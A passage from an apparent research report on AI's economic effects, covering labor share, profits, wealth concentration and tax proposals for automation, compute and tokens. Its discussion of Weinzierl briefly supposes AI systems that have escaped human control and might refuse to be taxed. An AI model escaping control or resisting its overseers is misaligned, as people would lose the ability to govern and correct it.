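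The figures for poor countries are probably too high. To protect privacy, Anthropic withholds the task label when few people in a country ask about that task. Where Claude has few users, only the most common requests remain, and those are often about software. In 20 of the 81 countries with complete data, every classified conversation belonged to a single occupational group. The data also omit China, where Anthropic doesn't operate. They omit businesses that connect to Claude through their own software too, and programming makes up an even larger share of those businesses' use.

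AI use has been spreading to lower-paid work. The average US wage of the occupations that people used Claude for fell from $82,353 to $77,845 in 13 months, as people used it more for education, sales and office tasks. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the wage index fell in 53 of 110 countries, compared with 32 of 108 in the previous three months. It fell faster in countries where English is an official language, perhaps because the models were trained on more English texts about those countries' laws, schools and businesses.

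### Gains and losses by income

Fan and Nguyen estimate that professionals, who make up 23 percent of workers in the United States, account for 84 percent of the time AI saves, while service and sales workers, who make up 15 percent, account for 4 percent. Fan and Nguyen do not determine whether workers or firms benefit. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, 85 percent of chatbot users said they spent the saved time on other tasks for the same employer, and their pay did not change.

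The people most exposed to AI were already better off than other workers. Median pay is $97,000 in highly exposed American occupations and $46,000 in the least exposed ones, according to Morgan Stanley research that Lichtenberg reports, and nearly 70 percent of workers in the highly exposed group have a bachelor's degree. If AI held back pay equally in all exposed jobs, it would narrow the gap between office workers and everyone else. But Apollo's estimates suggest that customer service representatives have lost more than financial analysts, though both are exposed.

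Workers without degrees may need more experience than graduates before they become hard to replace. In the ADP records, employment in occupations with many graduates has fallen for young workers at most levels of exposure to AI. In occupations with few graduates, employment for workers up to age 30 has lagged in the more exposed jobs. Young women have also seen steeper declines than young men because more of them work in highly exposed jobs.

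Young workers are not necessarily poor. A 23-year-old who fails to get a job as an analyst may have well-off parents and a good career later, although people who start work when jobs are scarce often earn less for years. None of these studies tracks household income, so they don't show whether a parent's or partner's earnings made up for the loss.

ADP's pay figures also miss much of what top earners receive because they leave out bonuses, commissions and company shares, which are largest in the highly paid jobs most exposed to AI. An engineer whose salary rose 3 percent while her shares doubled would show about the same pay growth as a clerk who got only a 3 percent raise.

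## National accounts, profits and household wealth

Payroll records leave out profits and most of what people gain from owning shares. Governments count profits in the national accounts, their statistics on what an economy produces and earns. The Federal Reserve estimates who owns US wealth.

### Two measures of the labor share

Both commonly used measures of the US labor share are at record lows. One comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The other, reported in International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), is employees' pay as a percentage of gross domestic income (GDI), the total income from production in the country.

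| | Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) | Employees' pay as a share of GDI |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% | 49.6% |
| Whose pay counts | Employees, plus an estimate for the self-employed | Employees only |
| Part of the economy | Businesses other than farms | Everything, including government and housing |
| Record | Lowest since the series began in 1947 | 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since 1929 |

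The "about 51 percent" that Axios gave as a share of national income appears to be an earlier reading of the second measure.

Each measure has known faults. BLS values an hour of a self-employed person's work at the average hourly pay of employees in the same sector, which is too much for a struggling shopkeeper and too little for a surgeon in private practice. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin calculated in 2013 that this method accounted for about a third of the decline BLS had reported up to then. The GDI measure leaves out the self-employed. Neither measure handles business owners well. Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick found that the profits of private American firms fall by about three quarters after the owner retires or dies, which means that much of the recorded profit was payment for the owner's work.

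Housing lowers labor's share of GDI because statisticians count the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves as income, and nobody earns a wage from it. The BLS measure leaves out owner-occupied homes and has still fallen to a record low, so housing can't be the main explanation for the decline.

Depreciation may matter more as AI spending grows. Both measures divide pay by gross income, which includes the money needed to replace worn-out equipment. Suppose an economy has a gross income of 100, of which 50 is pay and 16 replaces old machines. Firms then install chips that wear out quickly. Gross income rises to 104, but the extra 4 all goes to replacing the chips. Labor's share of gross income falls from 50 to 48 percent even though the owners are no richer, while its share of income after depreciation stays at 59.5 percent.

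BLS also revises its figures. It first put the share for the first quarter of 2026 at 54.1 percent (Scheid 2026, for S&P Global) and later at 53.7 percent. The drop from 52.8 to 52.7 percent between the second and third quarters is therefore too small to mean anything, but the fall from 63.9 percent in early 2000, reported in Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*, is far too large to be explained by revisions.

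### Who got the past year's growth

Nonfarm business output grew 2.6 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. People worked 0.2 percent more hours and hourly pay bought 0.7 percent more, so total pay bought about 0.9 percent more, but workers' share of output fell. If business prices rose as fast as consumer prices, workers got a little under a fifth of the year's growth, and most of the rest went to owners.

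After-tax corporate profits were 12.2 percent of GDP in the third quarter, up from 10.7 percent at the end of 2024 and 5.8 percent in 2000, according to Baker's *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (2026). The rise since 2024 is worth about $500 billion a year. Comparisons with 2000 exaggerate the longer trend, because profits were unusually low that year. Labor's share of national income in 2000 was near the top of the 60 to 65 percent range it had stayed in since the Second World War, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

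Companies' own reports show profits growing even faster than the national accounts do. Earnings per share at the large companies in the S&P 500 index rose 50 percent in the year to the second quarter, while after-tax profits in the national accounts rose 18.2 percent, according to Phillips's *A golden age of corporate profits* (2026). Part of the difference comes from Amazon, which added more than $50 billion to its profit because its stake in Anthropic had become more valuable. National accountants leave such gains out because a rise in the price of a share doesn't produce anything, though it does make Amazon's shareholders wealthier.

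### How much is due to AI

Most of the decline in labor's share came too early for AI to have caused it. The year-on-year changes in *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, imply that the BLS measure of labor's share was about 54.5 percent in early 2025. About five sixths of the drop since 2000 had happened by then, before companies used AI agents widely. In *'I don't think there's a floor'* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the productivity gains behind the low share to a decade of ordinary automation, cautious hiring and capital spending.

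The share has since fallen another 1.8 points in six quarters, about three times the average pace since 2000. That could be an effect of AI, but earlier declines also came in bursts, especially in the early 2000s and after the 2008 financial crisis.

Profits have risen in industries that have little to do with AI. Between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, they rose 303 percent in computers and electronics and 270 percent in the information industry, which fits an AI boom. But they also rose 590 percent in fossil fuels, 292 percent in chemicals (mostly drugs) and 111 percent in retail, while the economy grew 53.5 percent before adjusting for inflation. Baker blames industrial concentration, weaker unions, stronger patents and lower corporate taxes. Higher prices also contributed. In the second quarter of 2026, profits outside finance jumped by $401 billion, mainly because firms raised prices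 while their costs barely moved, according to Morgan Stanley research that Lichtenberg describes. Such price increases reduce what wages can buy even if the same people do the same work.

AI's clearest effect so far is on the firms that supply its equipment. Goldman Sachs expected AI infrastructure companies to produce more than half of the growth in S&P 500 earnings in the third quarter, and two chipmakers, Nvidia and Micron, to produce over a third of it. The growth of these companies lowers the national labor share even if their customers replace no workers, because more of the economy's income goes to firms that spend a small share of it on labor (the "superstar" effect).

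Some of the money also leaves the country. US net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion in 2026, up from about $50 billion a year until 2023. GDP counts an imported server as investment and subtracts the same amount as an import, so the net effect is zero. The pay and profit from building the server go to people abroad, including the South Korean chip workers who won a percentage of their employers' profits.

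### Does AI investment crowd out other jobs?

Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that AI can hold down wages before it replaces anyone. An economy has limited savings, building workers and materials. When technology companies bid for them to build data centers, financing and construction become more expensive, and other firms build fewer houses and factories. Data centers need very few staff. If $1 billion pays for either a data center with 100 permanent workers or a factory with 1,000, then building 100 data centers instead of 100 factories reduces the demand for labor by 90,000 workers. Those people will probably find other jobs, but competition for those jobs holds down pay. Krugman therefore expects slower wage growth, and possibly falling real wages, but no mass unemployment.

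The economist Neil Dutta wrote in Fortune (2025) that investors reward companies that announce AI spending, and that rising share prices encourage households to spend. In his account, the Federal Reserve then keeps interest rates higher than it otherwise would, which hurts housing in particular.

Krugman's argument depends on AI money coming out of other investment. Some of it comes from abroad, because the US imports more than it exports and finances the difference with foreign lending and investment. The AI boom also creates demand. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, describes two ways this is supposed to keep the US out of recession: shareholders spend part of their gains, and companies buy equipment and building materials and hire construction crews. Such spending creates jobs when many people are out of work, but mostly moves workers from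 one project to another when few are. US unemployment was 4.1 percent in September 2026, which favors Krugman's argument, though hiring was weak.

His claim about manufacturing is more doubtful. A manager quoted in the Federal Reserve's regional survey in September said the industry would be in recession without data centers. Factories that make cooling equipment or electrical gear gain orders from the boom, while other factories face higher borrowing costs.

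Researchers could test the argument by checking whether corporate borrowing costs rise after surprise announcements of large AI projects, and whether builders and manufacturers then cut their plans. They would have to allow for tariffs, which raised the cost of building materials and machinery in the same years. Comparing counties with and without data centers wouldn't test the argument, because higher interest rates affect the whole country. The end of the boom would offer another test. If AI investment dropped and housing and factory construction did not recover at similar interest rates, something else was holding them back.

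### Will the labor share recover?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, takes the opposite view in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*. It expects most workers displaced by AI to move into new occupations, as workers did after the arrival of industrial machinery, computers and the internet. By its figures, the US labor share stayed mostly between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023 and fell by an average of only 0.1 percentage points a year. ITIF argues from this history that AI won't destroy the tax base.

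That average doesn't show when the decline happened. The BLS share has fallen about 0.4 points a year since 2000, and ITIF's own figure for 2023 was 57 percent, the bottom of the range it calls stable. Labor's share can also fall even if every displaced worker finds a job, as in the simplest task model. A bookkeeper who loses a $60,000 job and takes a $40,000 one in a warehouse is still employed but earns a third less.

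The 1990s are the best precedent for ITIF's optimism. Daco notes that a few companies invested early and took the early gains, but cheaper software then spread through the economy and wages rose. If that happened again, hourly pay would grow faster than productivity for several years, and wages would rise in industries that use AI as well as those that sell it. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity grew 2.4 percent and real hourly pay grew 0.7 percent. Daco doubts that labor's share will stop falling at 50 percent while gains remain concentrated.

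### Who owns the shares

Krugman worries more about how unequally capital is owned. According to the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts, which combine quarterly totals with household surveys, the top 1 percent held about 32 percent of wealth in the third quarter of 2025, up from about 23 percent when the series began in 1989. Most of the increase came before ChatGPT's release. The top 0.1 percent hold 15 percent, by Barr's figures. The accounts leave out future Social Security benefits, which for many families are worth more than everything else they own, so the accounts overstate the gap in what people can expect to live on.

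Shares are more concentrated than wealth as a whole. The table uses Morgan Stanley's figures, as Lichtenberg reports them.

| Households by earnings | Value of shares | Yearly income from work | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 percent | $49.8 trillion | $8.3 trillion | 6.0 |
| Bottom 40 percent | $1.7 trillion | $1.8 trillion | 0.9 |

Household wealth rose by about $21 trillion between early 2024 and early 2026, and directly held shares accounted for half of that. The top fifth of earners own 87 percent of directly held shares and mutual funds. If the gains on shares were divided the same way, the top fifth gained about $9 trillion, more than they earn from work in a year, and everybody else gained $1.4 trillion. AI companies produced much of the growth in profits behind the rise in share prices, but falling interest rates or optimism can also raise prices, and a crash could reverse most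 of the gain.

Morgan Stanley calculated that a top-earning household needs its portfolio to rise 4 percent to offset a 1 percent loss of labor income. That seems far more than is needed to replace the lost money. One percent of the top fifth's pay is $83 billion, which a rise of less than 0.2 percent in the value of their shares would cover. A 4 percent rise would add $2 trillion, about 24 times the loss. The bank was probably calculating what would keep households' spending steady, since people spend only a few cents of each extra dollar of stock wealth.

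These are totals for large groups. Households headed by someone over 55 own 79 percent of shares, while the clearest job losses in the payroll data are among people under 26. Gains in other families' retirement accounts don't compensate a young analyst who can't find a first job.

Many of the biggest gains have been in companies whose shares the public can't buy. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and at $380 billion in February 2026. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a company valuation of $500 billion. After OpenAI's restructuring that month, its nonprofit foundation owned about 26 percent, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the rest.

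Both companies have been preparing to sell shares to the public, and Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI's sale could value it at up to $1 trillion. Until these sales, most savers' only exposure to the companies is through firms such as Amazon and Microsoft. A public sale would let ordinary savers and pension funds buy shares directly, but at a price that already includes the profits investors expect, so earlier owners would keep the gains made before the sale. Early access to such companies is one reason why rich investors may keep earning higher returns, as the models of wealth concentration assume.

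### What users gain

The national accounts show who gets the money, but much of the benefit of a new technology goes to people who pay less for something or get something better. In a 2004 paper, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. He estimated that they started with about 7 percent, and that competition eroded their extra profit by roughly 20 percent a year.

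Suppose an invention saves the economy $100 million a year. The inventor keeps $7 million in the first year and 20 percent less each year after that. After 16 years the inventor has kept $34 million of the $1.6 billion saved, or about 2 percent.

The estimate that innovators keep about 2 percent of the value they create is the strongest historical reason to expect AI's gains to spread. But the other 98 percent goes to everyone else, including companies that buy the technology, and their owners may keep part of it. The estimate is also an average for an era in which profits took a much smaller share of the economy than they do now. Even at 2 percent, AI's developers would keep about $1 trillion if AI eventually created $50 trillion of value.

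The price of AI has fallen as Nordhaus's estimate would suggest, only faster. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Answering PhD-level science questions with 75 percent accuracy cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. AI developers can't charge much for last year's abilities because competitors soon offer them for less. They earn their profits, if any, on the newest models, and customers who need only the older abilities get them almost free.

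Chip suppliers have been in a much stronger position. They have kept a large part of the gain because buyers want more chips than factories can make, and new factories take years to build. Barr describes one future in which AI becomes a cheap commodity and another in which a few firms dominate because they have the most data and computing power and can use AI to improve their own AI. Falling prices suggest the first but don't rule out the second, since a dominant firm could let its old models become cheap and charge a lot for its best one.

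Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson tried to measure users' gains directly by asking Americans how much they would need to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98. With 82 million users, that came to about $97 billion for 2024, they wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025. AI companies' revenue from American users in 2024 was about $7 billion. People aren't very good at pricing something they have never had to do without, so $97 billion is a rough figure, and AI has changed a lot since 2024. But even a quarter of it would be several times the companies' revenue.

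GDP misses most of this value because it counts goods and services at the price people pay. A free chatbot adds nothing except the advertising it carries. A $20 subscription adds $20 a month however capable the model is, unless statisticians adjust their price index for improvements in quality, which they have no good way to measure. GDP includes only final products, so it doesn't count a company's spending on AI separately. The gain appears only if the company's own output grows or the price index for that output falls.

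GDP can even fall when users gain. Suppose a tenant would have paid a lawyer $200 for a letter to a landlord and now gets an equally good one from a free chatbot. The tenant is $200 better off, the lawyer loses $200 of work, and GDP is $200 lower until the lawyer finds another client and the tenant spends the money on something else. The labor share reflects the lawyer's loss but not the tenant's gain, so the official figures probably understate how well off people are if they use AI a lot and don't sell anything it can do.

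Those people are not representative of the country. Barr cites a Federal Reserve household survey, published in May 2026, in which 43 percent of workers with graduate degrees said they had used AI in the past month, compared with 10 percent of workers with a high school education or less.

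## Economic models of taxing automation, capital and AI

So far the clearest gains from AI have gone to chip suppliers, shareholders and well-educated users. A government that wants to spread them more widely has to decide what to tax. The theory economists have developed over the past half century usually implies that governments should not tax machines, so anyone who wants to tax automation needs to explain why that conclusion doesn't hold.

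### Why economists usually leave machines untaxed

Most taxes shrink the economy a little because people change what they do to avoid them. Economists who study optimal taxation look for the taxes that pay for public services and redistribution with the smallest loss. This loss rises roughly with the square of the tax rate, so doubling a rate makes the loss about four times as large.

In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved that a government should leave firms' production choices undistorted even if it cares a great deal about inequality. Suppose a bakery can make a loaf with $2.00 of labor or $1.80 of oven time. If the government taxes ovens at 20 percent, oven time costs $2.16 a loaf and the bakery hires people instead. Every loaf then uses 20 cents more of the economy's resources, and the oven tax raises no money. The government would do better to leave ovens untaxed and tax the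 bread or the baker's income instead. The proof assumes the government can tax every kind of income and every consumer good at whatever rates it likes.

Economists also tend to advise against taxing the normal return to capital, which is the minimum return needed to persuade someone to invest. The tax compounds. If savings earn 5 percent and the government takes 40 percent of that, savers get 3 percent. Someone who saves for one year ends up with about 2 percent less than they would have without the tax, but someone who saves for 30 years ends up with 44 percent less. According to Korinek and Lockwood's summary of the standard lessons in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, governments should raise most of their money from taxes on pay and broad consumption, tax pollution and economic rents, and exempt the normal return.

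Automation can justify an exception to the rule that taxes should not distort production, because machines change wages. Redistributing through a high income tax discourages work. A small tax on robots raises the pay of the people whom robots would replace, so less redistribution has to come through the income tax. When the robot tax is small, the damage it does to production grows with the square of the tax rate, while the help to workers grows in proportion to the rate. A small enough tax therefore does more good than harm in these models, though the best rate remains an open question.

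### American taxes on workers and machines

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, argue that the United States does the opposite and subsidizes automation in effect. The tax rate on labor is above 28.5 percent, while the rate on equipment and software has fallen to about 5 percent, according to Brookings' *Does the U.S. tax code favor automation?*. (Brown, writing for MIT Sloan, gives 25 percent as labor's average over the last few decades.)

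Suppose a worker would do a job for $71.50 in take-home pay, and a machine's owner would supply the machine to do it for $76 after tax. Using the worker costs society less. But if the worker's pay is taxed at 28.5% and the machine owner's income at 5%, the firm pays $100 for the worker and $80 for the machine, so it automates.

The low rate on equipment comes mostly from depreciation rules that let firms deduct the cost of a machine immediately instead of over its useful life. Suppose the corporate tax rate is 21 percent and a firm buys software for $100 that will bring in $110 a year later. The firm saves $21 in tax now and pays $23.10 next year. If money earns 10 percent, those two amounts have the same present value, so the government collects nothing on net. If the software brought in $150, the firm would pay $31.50 next year, more than enough to offset the $21. Immediate deduction therefore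 exempts the normal return and taxes only what exceeds it, which is what the standard theory recommends. Firms that also deduct interest on borrowed money can end up with a negative tax rate.

Acemoglu and his co-authors reach a different conclusion partly because they assume that saving responds only moderately to its return. They also think that problems in the labor market already keep employment too low, so a high tax on labor does more harm than usual. According to Brookings' summary, their analysis suggests taxing labor at 9 percent and capital at 22 percent. In the published paper, they estimate that moving to the best combination of tax rates would raise employment by 4.02 percent and labor's share of income by 0.78 percentage points. The employment gain is large, but the gain in labor's share is only a small part of the 11 points it has lost since 2000.

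If Congress could not change the main rates that much, smaller reforms would still raise employment by 1.14 to 1.96 percent. It would also make sense to tax automation itself, because some of it is "so-so technology" that saves firms almost nothing. A tax that stopped only this kind of automation would reduce output very little.

*The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, denies that there is a gap to close between taxes on labor and capital. It puts the top federal rate at about 40 percent for both and attributes apparent differences mostly to the timing of deductions. Both sets of figures can be right. An owner pays about 40 percent on profits taxed first at the corporate level and again as dividends, but a firm deciding whether to buy one more machine faces a rate near 5 percent, which is the rate that affects automation.

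### How much revenue depends on who gets the income

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) calculate in *The future of tax policy* that about three quarters of federal revenue comes from labor. A shift of income from workers to owners of capital could therefore leave the government short of money just when more people need help.

A widely repeated estimate is that total tax revenue falls by 10 to 15 cents for each dollar that moves from workers to owners. Jennifer Harris gives this figure in an April 2026 *New York Times* essay, quoted in New Savanna's *How long can democracy withstand the assault of AI?* (2026). In the quoted passage she credits it only to "economists", so readers can't check the method. The figure would follow if the average tax rate on the lost labor income were 10 to 15 percentage points higher than the rate on the capital income that replaces it.

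Whether that is true depends on what the owner does with the dollar. Suppose the worker paid 25 cents on it in income and payroll taxes. If a company pays full corporate tax on the dollar and hands the rest to a shareholder in the top bracket, the government collects about 40 cents, 15 more than before. If the company keeps the profit and the shareholder doesn't sell, the government collects at most 21 cents, at least 4 less than before. It loses 10 to 15 cents only if deductions, foreign subsidiaries or other methods cut the owner's tax to 10 to 15 cents. World Commerce Review's projection of lower federal debt, mentioned earlier, assumes that the government gains.

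Losing 13.5 cents in tax on each dollar that shifts from labor to capital need not shrink total revenue. In the hypothetical economy that grows from 100 to 110 while labor's share falls from 60 to 54 percent, taxes of 28.5 percent on labor income and 15 percent on capital income raise 23.1 before AI and 24.5 after it, compared with 25.4 if labor's share had held steady. Revenue falls below its old level only if labor's share drops below about 44 percent, which fits ITIF's view that only a dramatic and lasting fall would erode the tax base. *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026) likewise projects that fast AI growth would raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion in 2030 despite a falling labor share. The federal deficit that year would be about ten times that amount (Axios, *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*, 2026).

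### Small robot taxes that shrink over time

Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles argue in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022) that a robot tax should be temporary. In their model, young people choose between routine and non-routine occupations, but people already in routine jobs can't switch. A robot tax protects the wages of these older workers but makes routine work too attractive to young people choosing a career. The best tax is around 5 percent in the first decade, shrinks over the next two, and is zero once the current routine workers have retired.

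In 2023, Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning derived a formula for the best tax that depends less on a particular model and needs mainly an estimate of how much the technology lowers wages at each level of pay. Using Acemoglu and Restrepo's evidence on industrial robots, they calculated a tax between 1 and 3.7 percent. They also showed that the best tax may fall as automation spreads, even though inequality is rising. Uwe Thuemmel found a similar pattern that year. In his model, the best US robot tax is positive, but its benefits are small and become negligible as robots get cheaper.

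A tax of around 3 percent would hardly slow automation. It would raise the price of a $100,000 robot to $103,000. A firm that expected to save 30 percent by replacing workers would still replace them, and the tax would deter only firms that expected to save almost nothing.

These results also assume that the machines compete with fairly low-paid workers, so that protecting their wages reduces inequality. But AI so far affects many well-paid people. Median pay in highly exposed American occupations is about twice that in the least exposed ones, so a tax that protected analysts' salaries could widen the gap between them and cleaners. Thuemmel's theory allows for this, since the best policy can be a subsidy for robots instead of a tax. The case for taxing AI to reduce inequality would get stronger if office workers fell behind manual workers.

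### Who pays a tax on capital

A tax on all capital would raise far more money than a robot tax, but the owners of capital may not end up paying it. Albrecht assumes, as Caselli and Manning do in their theorem, that savers will supply any amount of capital at a fixed after-tax return. Under that assumption, if the government taxes capital, savers supply less of it until the pre-tax return rises enough to compensate them. Firms then pay more for machines, and workers have less equipment and earn less.

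The table shows the long-run effect of a tax that raises the cost of using capital by 10 percent. Capital initially receives 40 of the economy's 100 units of income, and the number of workers is fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labor | Fall in the capital stock | Fall in total pay | Revenue from the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 15% | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 27% | 3.4 | 2.9 |

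Workers lose more than the capital tax raises, so they would be worse off even if the government gave them all the revenue. Albrecht argues that the tax leaves workers even worse off when firms can easily substitute between capital and labor. That would count against the global capital tax that Trammell and Patel want, because they expect AI to make substitution easy. In this example, wages fall by about the same amount at every elasticity of substitution, but capital shrinks much more when substitution is easy, which leaves less revenue to give back. A treaty between all countries would stop owners from moving their money abroad, but they could still save less.

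The result depends heavily on the assumption that savers insist on a fixed return. In the model by Moll and colleagues, people supply more capital only if the return rises, so owners would bear part of the tax. Owners would also bear any tax on economic rent, which is by definition the return beyond what it took to get them to invest. Existing machines remain after the tax takes effect, so owners pay most of it for some years.

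In this example, the problem first gets worse as labor matters less to production. If capital already gets 80 percent of income and the elasticity is 1, the same tax cuts wages by 32 percent. Workers lose 6.3 units, while the tax raises 5.0. The objection no longer applies when additional machines stop making workers more productive, because the tax then has no wage gains to destroy. Albrecht treats an economy in which labor earns nothing as a different case. A capital tax there would still slow the growth of the economy and of any payments the tax funded, but people without capital would otherwise have nothing.

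### Taxing consumption first and AI systems later

Korinek and Lockwood ask what governments should tax on the way to that economy. They divide the future into two stages. In the first, labor's share of income shrinks, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems use a growing share of output.

Taxes on pay can't support a government through stage 1. In a simple model, the most that a labor tax can raise, as a share of output, is:

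labor's share ÷ (1 + ε × labor's share)

Here ε is the percentage by which people work more when they keep 1 percent more of their pay. If ε is 0.5 and labor gets 60 percent of income, labor taxes can raise at most 46 percent of output. If labor gets 20 percent, the most they can raise is 18 percent, and that would take a 91 percent tax on everybody's pay. All US taxes together now raise about 25 percent of GDP. With ε at 0.5, labor taxes alone couldn't raise that much once labor's share fell below 29 percent.

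Korinek and Lockwood recommend moving to consumption taxes. A steady consumption tax works like a tax on all pay and all the wealth people already own. Someone with $100,000 in savings and $100,000 in pay can buy $160,000 of goods under a 25 percent sales tax, the same as if the government had taken 20 percent of both amounts. But the tax doesn't penalize saving, because the rate is the same whether the person spends the money now or in 30 years. Replacing every US tax would require a rate of about 37.5 percent.

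Consumption taxes fall more heavily on the poor, who spend most of what they have. Korinek and Lockwood answer that a government can tax each household's income minus its savings at rising rates and pay out the money equally. In their model of an economy without labor, the ideal consumption tax rate has no upper limit, because a very high rate would make everyone's consumption almost equal without discouraging investment. In practice, people can evade consumption taxes or do untaxed work at home. If such problems cap the rate, Korinek and Lockwood find that a moderate tax on capital income becomes worthwhile too.

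They would also tax economic rents more heavily in both stages. These rents include the value of unimproved land, radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites, datasets that nobody can copy and monopoly profits. Rents are hard to recognize. If one AI company in ten succeeds, its huge profit may only make up for the nine failures, and taxing it would discourage investment in new companies.

Consumption taxes would miss most of the economy in stage 2. A handful of owners might have everything they want and let their AI companies reinvest nearly all earnings in data centers, power plants and better AI. Korinek and Lockwood compare a tax on such companies to harvesting a growing tree. In the simplest case, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at about 4 percent a year. The tax applies to everything the AI system has left after its own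 spending, including its capital, so it resembles a wealth tax more than an income tax.

Suppose an AI system's resources grow from 100 to 120 in a year. A 4 percent tax gives people 4.8 and leaves 115.2 to grow further. A 20 percent tax gives them 24 but leaves 96, so the tax raises less in every later year. If people are less willing to trade consumption now for consumption later, as evidence suggests, the best rate rises to about 11 percent.

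| Proposed tax | What it falls on | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | Productive equipment | Avoid, unless consumption taxes have reached their limit | Useful for robots that AI systems own |
| Compute (AI chips and computing power) | Productive equipment | Avoid, unless consumption taxes have reached their limit | Useful |
| Tokens (units of text that a model processes) | Consumption, if businesses are exempt | Useful | Less useful |
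| Robot services and digital services for households | Consumption | Useful | Less useful |

Korinek and Lockwood rate robot and compute taxes poorly for stage 1 because they judge them as ways to raise money. They accept that such taxes could also steer inventors toward tools that help workers, as Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have proposed. Steering works only while workers still earn enough for it to matter.

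Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, thinks the changes Korinek and Lockwood recommend are less radical than they look. Most rich countries already tax consumption, and American retirement accounts make the income tax resemble a consumption tax for most households. If AI makes the economy much richer, the necessary rates would also be fairly low. He worries more about people who lose their careers. Korinek and Lockwood's model gives everyone an equal payment because it has no other way to redistribute. Weinzierl would use the money to subsidize work instead, including unpaid work that means a lot to the people who do it. Korinek and Lockwood cite research by Korinek and Megan Juelfs that supports subsidizing work only if it has benefits that workers overlook, such as structure in their day, or benefits for others, such as political stability.

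Weinzierl also defends capital taxes because they may make the tax system acceptable to voters, a benefit the theory leaves out. Most countries tax dividends and profits against economists' advice, perhaps for this reason. Voters' acceptance could be worth more than the investment the taxes discourage, especially if a few owners of AI had become enormously rich. He finds stage 2 confusing if AI systems have escaped human control, because it is unclear why they would let anyone tax them.

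### Taxing the people who gain

In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik also work out how heavily a government would have to tax the people who build AI to compensate the people AI replaces. The table applies their formulas to a simple case with two groups of equal size and equal starting pay. One group, the builders, does all the work of making AI.

| Productivity of AI production (start = 1) | Output | Builders' pay before tax | Replaced workers' pay before transfers | Tax on builders that restores replaced workers' old pay | Tax on builders that splits income equally |
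|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 106 | 141 | 71 | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | 125 | 200 | 50 | 25% | 38% |
| 9 | 167 | 300 | 33 | 22% | 44% |
| 25 | 260 | 500 | 20 | 16% | 48% |

If the government wants only to keep replaced workers from becoming worse off, the tax rises until AI production is four times as productive and then falls, because builders' incomes outgrow the cost of the transfers. If it wants both groups to share the gains equally, the tax keeps rising.

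The model makes these transfers easy by assuming that people work the same amount whatever the tax. Realistically, builders would work less under a 48 percent tax, leaving less AI to share. Governments would also have to identify who had gained and who had lost. When one company has a monopoly on AI, its profits are at first too small to pay for the transfers, so builders have to pay too. Later, a tax on those profits alone is enough. Jackson and Kanik found that breaking the monopoly, capping its prices or taxing away all its profits leaves builders better off after tax than a partial profit tax does.

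### A capital tax or shared ownership

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, by Jakub Growiec, Klaus Prettner and Maciej Szkróbka, compares two ways to share the income from capital. The government can tax capital income and pay everybody a universal basic income, or it can give everybody an ownership stake in capital (universal basic capital). In the paper's model, a tax that takes half of all capital income gives people the same incomes as stakes that amount to half of all capital.

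A basic income and an ownership stake could diverge in value over time. If the economy grew 10 percent a year, a fixed payment that started at 25 percent of output would be worth less than 4 percent after 20 years. An ownership stake grows with the capital, but a basic income does so only if the law ties it to capital income. Owners would have a reason to lobby against that link, and to hide or move their capital every year that the tax applied. Growiec and his co-authors therefore lean toward shared ownership, provided that nobody can sell or accumulate the stakes, because rich people would otherwise soon buy them.

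The government still has to acquire the capital. If it buys shares, it needs tax revenue first. If it forces companies to hand over shares, investors will treat the rule like a capital tax on their future investments, so Albrecht's objection applies to shared ownership too. Experience with existing public funds can show more about this than the model can.

The paper also concludes that a token tax would be the least effective policy in the long run, because the owners of chips and robots would collect nearly all the income, leaving little software income to tax. This matters less for real token taxes, since the price of a token also covers the chips that produced it. Growiec and his co-authors are more favorable to taxes on land and energy, which can't easily move abroad, although natural resources earn only a small share of income today.

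### The token-tax bill of August 2026

On August 6, 2026, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and two other Democrats introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the US House, which referred it to two committees. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), large AI companies would pay 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their revenue from AI, whichever is higher. Both rates would rise if unemployment went above 5 percent. A new agency modeled on the New Deal's Works Progress Administration would spend the money on jobs in areas such as housing construction, child care and elder care.

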